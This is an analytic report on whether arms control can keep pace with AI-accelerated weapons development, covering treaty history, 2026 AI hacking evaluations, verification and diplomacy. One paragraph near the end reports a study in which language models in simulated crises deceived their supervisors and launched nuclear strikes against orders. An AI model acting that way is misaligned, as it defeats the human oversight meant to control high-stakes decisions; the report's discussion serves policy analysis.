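Treaties would go out of date sooner. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology. If weapons developed ten times faster, those eight years would bring about as much change as there was between the *Dreadnought* and the cruise missiles of the 1980s. The first amendment to the chemical weapons lists took thirteen months from proposal to adoption, enough time at that speed for almost eleven years' worth of advances in chemistry. Treaties that name types or set numbers would be affected most. The general ban on chemical weapons would last longer, because it does not depend on a list.

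New weapons would also arrive closer together. The nine weapons compared earlier appeared over 114 years, but at the faster pace they would appear in a little more than eleven. Diplomats spent about 48 years in total negotiating the ten rules that took effect. To fit that work into the shorter period, they would need to run more than four sets of talks at once on average, often with the same few experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the weapons of such a period to include engineered diseases, swarms of tiny armed drones and much larger nuclear arsenals. They calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit into a single large aircraft hangar. If they are right, an inspector could easily miss such an arsenal.

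Deterrence could become less stable even if no weapon worked perfectly. Winter-Levy thinks what matters is whether a state turns AI progress into an advantage faster than its rivals adapt. If it does, the rivals go through periods when they are vulnerable. Some of these periods would be hard to see coming. Other countries would notice if a state filled the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice if it started using AI to analyze the satellite images it already had.

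Pruet and colleagues also argue that a government that is behind has little reason to attack if it believes it has time to respond. It has more reason if it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon, because waiting might leave it worse off than fighting. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that leaders would still hesitate, since nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target and a 95 per cent chance of destroying an enemy's arsenal is not good enough. Their argument is weaker for a frightened government that thinks it is about to lose than for a calm one with a lead.

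Governments would also learn less from their mistakes. The direct line between Washington and Moscow came eight months after the missile crisis showed the need for it. If weapons development were ten times faster, weapons would advance in those eight months as much as they otherwise would in almost seven years. Other lessons took much longer. Robert McNamara did not learn about most of the Soviet short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba until thirty years after the crisis.

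Some of this progress would help defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse list protections that could also be developed sooner, such as better protective equipment and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs. But governments would have to buy and install these, which is slower than developing them.

### Evidence from 2026

Among military skills, the evidence is clearest for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack that AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, against a small network with weak defences. A newer version succeeded in six of ten and also broke into a simulated industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

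AISI then built harder networks with the help of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had strong security and no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that experts had spent five months building the network and that the models beat it the first time AISI tried them. This made the test obsolete, and faster weapons development might make a treaty obsolete in the same way.

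Real networks are harder targets than the one in AISI's test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test on real software and hardware, found that the model solved none of the most difficult tasks and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 17 per cent for the earlier model. Even so, the test conditions can't explain the size of the improvement within eight months, because the earlier OpenAI model failed on the same network.

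AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete on its own, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Newer models have since beaten that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Governments in Geneva have just allowed two years for drafting a text on autonomous weapons. Over that time, the length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one.

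Hacking ability is also an unusual weapon because nobody has to set out to build it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that this ability is increasingly a by-product of models getting better at programming and working independently. A rival therefore has no missile tests to watch or special factories to count, and the same model may also be writing ordinary software for a bank.

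Codebreaking also suits AI, because it needs few experiments and a mathematician can check the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fields of pure reasoning, including codebreaking, to speed up first. Pruet and colleagues write that advances in codebreaking could damage deterrence, because a government that cannot trust its messages may misread a crisis.

Replacing old cryptography is slow because every organisation that uses it has to change its systems. About a decade ago the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a competition for ciphers that could resist quantum computers. Pruet and colleagues think organisations would have needed many years to adapt even if cryptographers had produced trustworthy replacements quickly. They also worry that AI's progress in mathematics could threaten the replacements.

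AI research itself also appears to be speeding up. METR, an independent evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

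These figures are very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They also concern AI research, where experiments are programs that run on a computer, an advantage that weapons research mostly lacks. If weapons research did speed up by the same 1.9 times, an 18-year lag would contain about 34 years of progress at the earlier pace, which is serious but far less than 180.

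The warning signs may be hard to recognize in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

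### Testing, production and adoption

No comparable evidence exists yet for missiles, submarines or nuclear weapons, where much of the work is physical. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of how AI has affected science in general, and they cite two opposite expectations. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down if good predictions from a wrong theory kept researchers from looking for a better one.

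Armies then have to use what scientists discover. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well the forces absorb it, and compared the forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucracy to hold states back even if the technology changed overnight, especially where a mistake could start a nuclear war. The British government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (DSIT and NCSC, 2026) warns of a similar gap in defensive work, where a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities.

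Kapoor and Narayanan make a general argument of this kind in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but slowly, because people and organisations have to change before they can make full use of it. They also stress the gap between a model's benchmark scores and its usefulness in real work. The 2026 evidence is compatible with such a gap, since there is a clear test of whether a model has broken into a simulated network but no clear test of whether a new weapon will help win a war.

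Their argument is weaker for armies that are already fighting. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper by Dasdan (2025), points to the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones while governments elsewhere discussed rules for weapons. An army that is losing soldiers every day has less patience with procurement rules. Even if adoption is slow on average, a state that adopts quickly leaves its rivals exposed.

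If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that organisations change slowly, fewer new weapons will reach armies than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. But foreign ministries are organisations too, so treaties will not come any sooner.

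## Whether agreements could come faster

For the ten rules that took effect, governments spent a total of about 236 years waiting to start negotiations and 48 years negotiating. Ending every negotiation on the day it opened would have cut the combined time by only a sixth, while halving the wait would have cut it by more than two-fifths. Starting earlier would therefore have helped more than negotiating faster. If weapons developed ten times faster, governments would need to do both, because several of the negotiations would be too long even without the wait.

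States have tried to save time by agreeing before a weapon is useful, by writing rules broad enough to cover future weapons, and by disarming in parallel without a treaty. Another approach, using AI to check and negotiate agreements, is still mostly a proposal.

### Agreeing before anyone needs the weapon

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue for restraint before a technology reaches armies in forms that are hard to restrict. This could remove the wait for an agreement, since no government would have to give up a weapon its forces relied on. Early restraint worked for bombs in orbit, and governments signed four other treaties between 1959 and 1977 that seemed to require them to give up little.

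| Treaty | Signed | What it bans | Inspection | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | December 1959 | military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica | any party may visit any station at any time | none serious |
| Seabed Treaty | February 1971 | weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone | observation, then consultation | none |
| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | making and keeping germ weapons | none | a large Soviet programme |
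| Environmental Modification Convention | May 1977 | large-scale manipulation of nature as a weapon | none | none |

In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted the kind of inspection in Antarctica that it was refusing at the test ban talks in Geneva. Foreign inspectors in Antarctica could learn nothing that would help them in a war.

The Seabed Treaty was harder to settle. The Soviet draft of 1969 would have banned all military use of the ocean floor, but the US Navy had listening devices there to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which neither navy wanted to put there, because a missile on a moving submarine is much harder to find than one fixed to the seabed.

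The Environmental Modification Convention was only partly early, because American aircraft had already seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail from 1967 to 1972 to muddy North Vietnam's supply route. The convention bans only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", and its negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres. Cloud seeding over a smaller area, with brief and mild effects, would probably still be legal.

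Each of these treaties took one and a half to three years to go from the first draft or formal invitation to signature, even though hardly anyone wanted the weapons. If weapons technology advanced ten times faster, governments would have to start well before a weapon looked plausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some agreements, such as one to share power after AI overtakes people, are feasible only before the acceleration begins.

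Shaw and colleagues have tried to start such a process. In April 2026 their institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar, California, to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers published seven principles, one of which would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control. The principles are not binding, and the next conference is planned for April 2027. Official forums have done less. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had already deleted every mention of AI from the draft.

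### The test case of germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can go wrong when an agreement is easy to reach. Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1968. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for a treaty. Germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

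The treaty's definition is very broad, covering all germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The chemical convention later used a similar test, called the general purpose criterion. But the biological treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. From 1973 it built Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,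 defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection helps explain the failure. In the numerical example given earlier, a weapon worth 15 to a cheat needs no inspection, because the savings from the deal outweigh the gain from cheating. A weapon worth 40 needs extensive inspection. In 1972 American officials saw germ weapons as the first kind. The next year, scientists developed genetic engineering, and Soviet laboratories later used it to try to make germs that resisted antibiotics. The value of germ weapons rose, but the treaty still had no inspections.

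Negotiators later tried to add inspectors through a protocol, which they worked on from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) attributes the failure to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, made worse because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons.

The convention still had some value, since most states seem to have obeyed it and a government that breaks it has to hide the work. But the contrast with Antarctica suggests that governments should agree on inspection while the sites hold no secrets, even if the weapon does not yet seem worth the trouble.

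### Rules written by purpose or effect

If an existing rule covers a new weapon when it appears, there is no need to wait for and negotiate a new agreement. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) tested how a rule's wording affects such coverage in an experiment with 450 national security lawyers. Each wrote a legal brief on whether a fictional satellite treaty restricted a fictional new satellite, and the most persuasive won prizes from a $25,000 pool.

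Canfil varied three things. The treaty's wording was either specific or general. For example, one version referred to satellites orbiting a "planetary barycenter" and the other to satellites orbiting any "gravitational centerpoint". The satellite used either familiar or entirely new technology. The client was either an impartial registry or the government that had invented the satellite and badly wanted to use it.

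When the treaty's wording was specific, lawyers readily applied it to the familiar satellite but not to the new one, a difference of almost five points on a seven-point scale. When the wording was general, they tended to find both satellites restricted. Lawyers working for the interested government reached nearly the same conclusions as those working for the registry, but for different reasons. The government's lawyers warned their client about its credibility, while the registry's lawyers relied on the text.

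The experiment is good evidence about how lawyers read treaties, but governments do not always follow their lawyers. In Canfil's historical case, a treaty's general wording did lead a government to restrict a new weapon, though only after ten years. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 does not specifically mention tear gas, but it bans poisonous "or other gases". The United States was not a party to it in 1965, when news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using powerful new tear gases in combat. In 1969 an official review concluded that the balance of opinion probably favoured reading the protocol to cover tear gas. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war, with exceptions such as rescue missions, and the United States ratified the protocol that year.

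Canfil's other case, Novichok, is less convincing. The Chemical Weapons Convention already covered this nerve agent, which was used in Salisbury in 2018, through its general ban, known as the general purpose criterion. He argues that the convention was too specific to cover Novichok and that other states therefore could not accuse Russia of a breach. The case instead shows that a treaty can combine a general ban with specific lists, and that only the lists go out of date.

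A standing body can update such lists, but not quickly. The first change to the chemical lists took thirteen months, with Russia objecting. Even if nobody objects, a change can take about a year. The convention gives the OPCW's Executive Council up to 90 days to make a recommendation and governments another 90 days to object, and the change takes effect 180 days after that.

General wording also has to be based on a category that people recognise. The Geneva Protocol could cover new tear gases as well as chlorine because both are gases. No existing ban as easily covers a weapon that is new because no person chooses its target, so governments still disagree about whether current law requires human control.

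### Matching withdrawals in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical (short-range, battlefield) nuclear weapons and take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, credit the announcements with removing at least 25,000 weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. According to Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, the American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, its largest fall in so short a time.

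The 1991 negotiation took only eight days, but it came 38 years after American troops first took nuclear artillery to Europe, in 1953. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush's steps took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years before. The two governments acted in 1991 because a failed coup in Moscow that August had made them afraid of losing control of Soviet weapons. An opposition movement in Azerbaijan had tried to seize some.

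The withdrawals were also slower than the announcements. The United States planned to finish by 1998 but took until 2003. Sokov and Potter estimate that Russia took several years longer.

Without an agreed text, the two sides soon disagreed about what they had promised. The Americans took "central storage" to mean depots far from the launchers, while the Russians took it to mean any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases. Neither side had a right to check the other's compliance. In 2004 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound, but in 2018 it called the initiatives "fully relevant". Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding, verified treaty, but the United States was not ready for them and the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards.

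Later presidents tried to repeat the method. In 2001 George W. Bush suggested to Vladimir Putin that they cut long-range weapons without a formal agreement, but Putin insisted on a treaty, and they settled for a very short one. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed a further cut by joint declaration, but Russia refused unless talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

Parallel steps seem to work when both governments already want to get rid of the weapon, as they did in 1991. They nearly eliminate negotiating time but do little to shorten the wait until both governments are willing to act. They are also as easy to reverse as to announce. That mattered less in 1991 because the two sides dismantled most of the weapons, whereas a promise not to run a piece of software would leave nothing to dismantle.

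### AI for inspectors

AI would speed up agreements mostly by shortening negotiations, since the longest negotiations involved disputes about inspection. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of plans, simulations and small tests, and no arms control treaty yet depends on AI.

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, recommends using AI to digitise the declarations that states submit about their chemical industries and check them for inconsistencies. It also suggests using AI to analyse satellite images before an inspection, identify chemicals from complex laboratory readings and train inspectors in simulated plants. Human experts would still make the final judgements. The working group found that the OPCW would first need secure computers, rules for handling data and staff who could evaluate the software.

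The same working group warned that AI could make cheating harder to spot. Chemists can increasingly run automated laboratories remotely, with fewer skilled people on site, which could remove some of the signs inspectors look for.

AI could help analysts look for signs of biological weapons work without entering a laboratory, by combining states' voluntary declarations with public and commercial data. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, states resist inspections of their biological laboratories because legitimate research looks much like weapons work, involves commercial secrets and leaves little evidence after a quick cleaning. But AI would only identify places worth asking about, and *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, 2026) concludes that it cannot replace human judgement about compliance.

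Nuclear inspectors can measure physical things. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the permitted SS-25, which carried one and looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody has an equivalent test for an AI system. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but not well enough to convince a rival.

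States could instead monitor the computers used to train AI. An issue of AMC Insights (2026), published by a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, found that international organisations use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has cameras and seals in nuclear plants. The article proposes similar continuous monitoring of AI data centres, backed up by visits. It lists three limits to the comparison with nuclear monitoring, the first of which is that a cluster of chips that could train a military model can also train a medical one.

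Daley examines a possible agreement of this kind between the United States and China. Each would declare any training run above a set amount of computing power and let the other monitor it. Daley worries that better analysis would also make monitoring riskier for the inspected side. Even summary records of chip use, combined with satellite images and hiring data, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how fast a country could mobilise its computers. The inspected side would then release less data, and its rival would be less certain and inclined to ask for more. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their method would work against a hostile intelligence service.

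In Coe and Vaynman's model, software that found more cheating in the same data could make some agreements possible. If the software also extracted more secrets, the inspected state would tolerate less openness, and an agreement might still be impossible.

Developing monitoring technology early would help, but it has been slow work in the past. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring nuclear explosions before those methods could be used for the 1996 test ban. Daley thinks a similar effort for AI would need short, repeated trials that could begin before governments reach any agreement.

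A lack of better instruments does not seem to have been the main constraint, though. Satellites and sensors did not get worse in the 2000s, but according to another issue of AMC Insights (2026), governments concluded no agreements with independent verification in that decade, after concluding 17 in the 1990s.

### AI at the negotiating table

Pruet and colleagues include among the open technical questions for international security what would let AI surpass people in negotiation tactics, and they see a possible benefit for diplomacy. In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a competition in which AI agents designed by people conducted more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Friendlier agents generally did better. But these agents bargained over deals with known pay-offs, whereas a government at an arms control conference often has not decided how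 much a weapon is worth to it.

AI advisers could also make a crisis worse. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that placed twelve language models in simulated high-stakes situations. Some took catastrophic actions or deceived their supervisors without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Models that reasoned longer were not safer. Newer models may behave differently, but a foreign ministry would want proof of that before relying on their advice.

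If AI had made the talks on the 1963 test ban ten times faster, the lag would have been just under 14 years instead of 18. Software can suggest wording, compare drafts and look for trades that people miss. But the Russian delegation in Geneva in November 2026 reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations on autonomous weapons, and better drafting would not have changed that.

### Would shocks come sooner?

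Several treaties followed a crisis, so faster weapons development might shorten the wait for agreements by bringing crises forward. The Cuban missile crisis came a little over 17 years after the first nuclear test, and the test ban came nine months after the crisis. If weapons and crises had moved ten times faster while diplomats worked at the old pace, the crisis would have come after about 21 months and the treaty about nine months later. In those two and a half years, weapons would have made 25 years' worth of progress at the old pace. That is more than the 18 years' worth in the actual lag, but far less than the 180 years' worth they would have made if the lag had stayed the same length.

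This calculation is too optimistic. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban finished in ten days partly because their predecessors had spent almost five years on the subject, and the faster timetable leaves no time for that work. Hiroshima also shows that even an enormous shock does not produce a treaty if only one side has the weapon.

The more serious objection is that people can learn only from a disaster they survive. Poison gas, the fallout that hit the *Lucky Dragon* and the Starfish Prime test did limited damage. An engineered disease that spread around the world, or a nuclear war that began because one side thought it had found the other's submarines, might leave no working governments to learn from it, or might give one state such a lead that it no longer needed an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis helped diplomacy because it stopped short of war, partly through luck.

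### The case against hurrying

A rule made quickly may cover the wrong things. The 1899 ban on gas shells did not cover the gas cylinders used at Ypres. An expiry date limits how long a bad rule lasts, but it can also end a rule before it is needed, as when the five-year ban on bombing expired before the first air raid. Expiry dates would work even worse in a period of fast progress. Reviewing rules every few months would be safer, if governments were willing to meet that often.

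Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that limits on AI would bind only the United States, because American courts enforce treaties while the Chinese government would sign to slow its rival down and then cheat. They think China wants rules because it is behind in the most capable models and the chips to run them. They also consider verification impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief, help break into a computer and design proteins.

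In the 1950s, the United States began sharing nuclear technology for civilian use under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, and some of the materials and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. An agreement that promised to share AI as a reward for restraint could likewise spread the abilities it was meant to contain.

The Soviet germ programme supports part of this argument, since an agreement without inspection did bind the more open country more tightly. But the argument is weaker for things that can be observed from a distance. Any country with good radar can see a destructive test of an anti-satellite weapon, and a very large data centre is hard to build in secret. Dodge and Hochberg also assume that a government which is behind wants only to catch up. But in 1972 the Soviet Union accepted a limit on missile defences, in which the United States had the better technology,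 and both countries benefited from not having to build them.

Their objection applies most strongly to a ban on a useful capability that leaves no trace. This gives governments a reason to begin with limits on visible acts, and to agree in advance how they will respond if someone breaks those limits.

### AI diplomacy in 2026

Shaw and colleagues note that diplomats have moved faster on AI than on arms control, though in more general terms. Governments held summits on AI at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Separate summits on military AI took place in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel, which published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) eleven months later.

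On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within twelve months on a worldwide framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Of the ten arms control rules that took effect, only the battleship limits and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit took less than a year to negotiate. A few governments that already wanted a deal negotiated each one.

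Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits them to share warnings of serious incidents and, "where appropriate", to accept outside testing. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

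Under an accord with the American government, signed at the White House on 29 September, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Four months from signing to standards is fast, but the accord is a voluntary one between a single government and companies, and it includes no promise to a rival state.

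The United States and China have made less progress with each other. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI and issued no joint statement. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. That July China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt by China to write the rules itself.

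Daley thinks the two governments might agree to warn each other of large training runs even while they compete, provided neither expects a short lead to become permanent. A government that does expect this has little reason to warn its rival.
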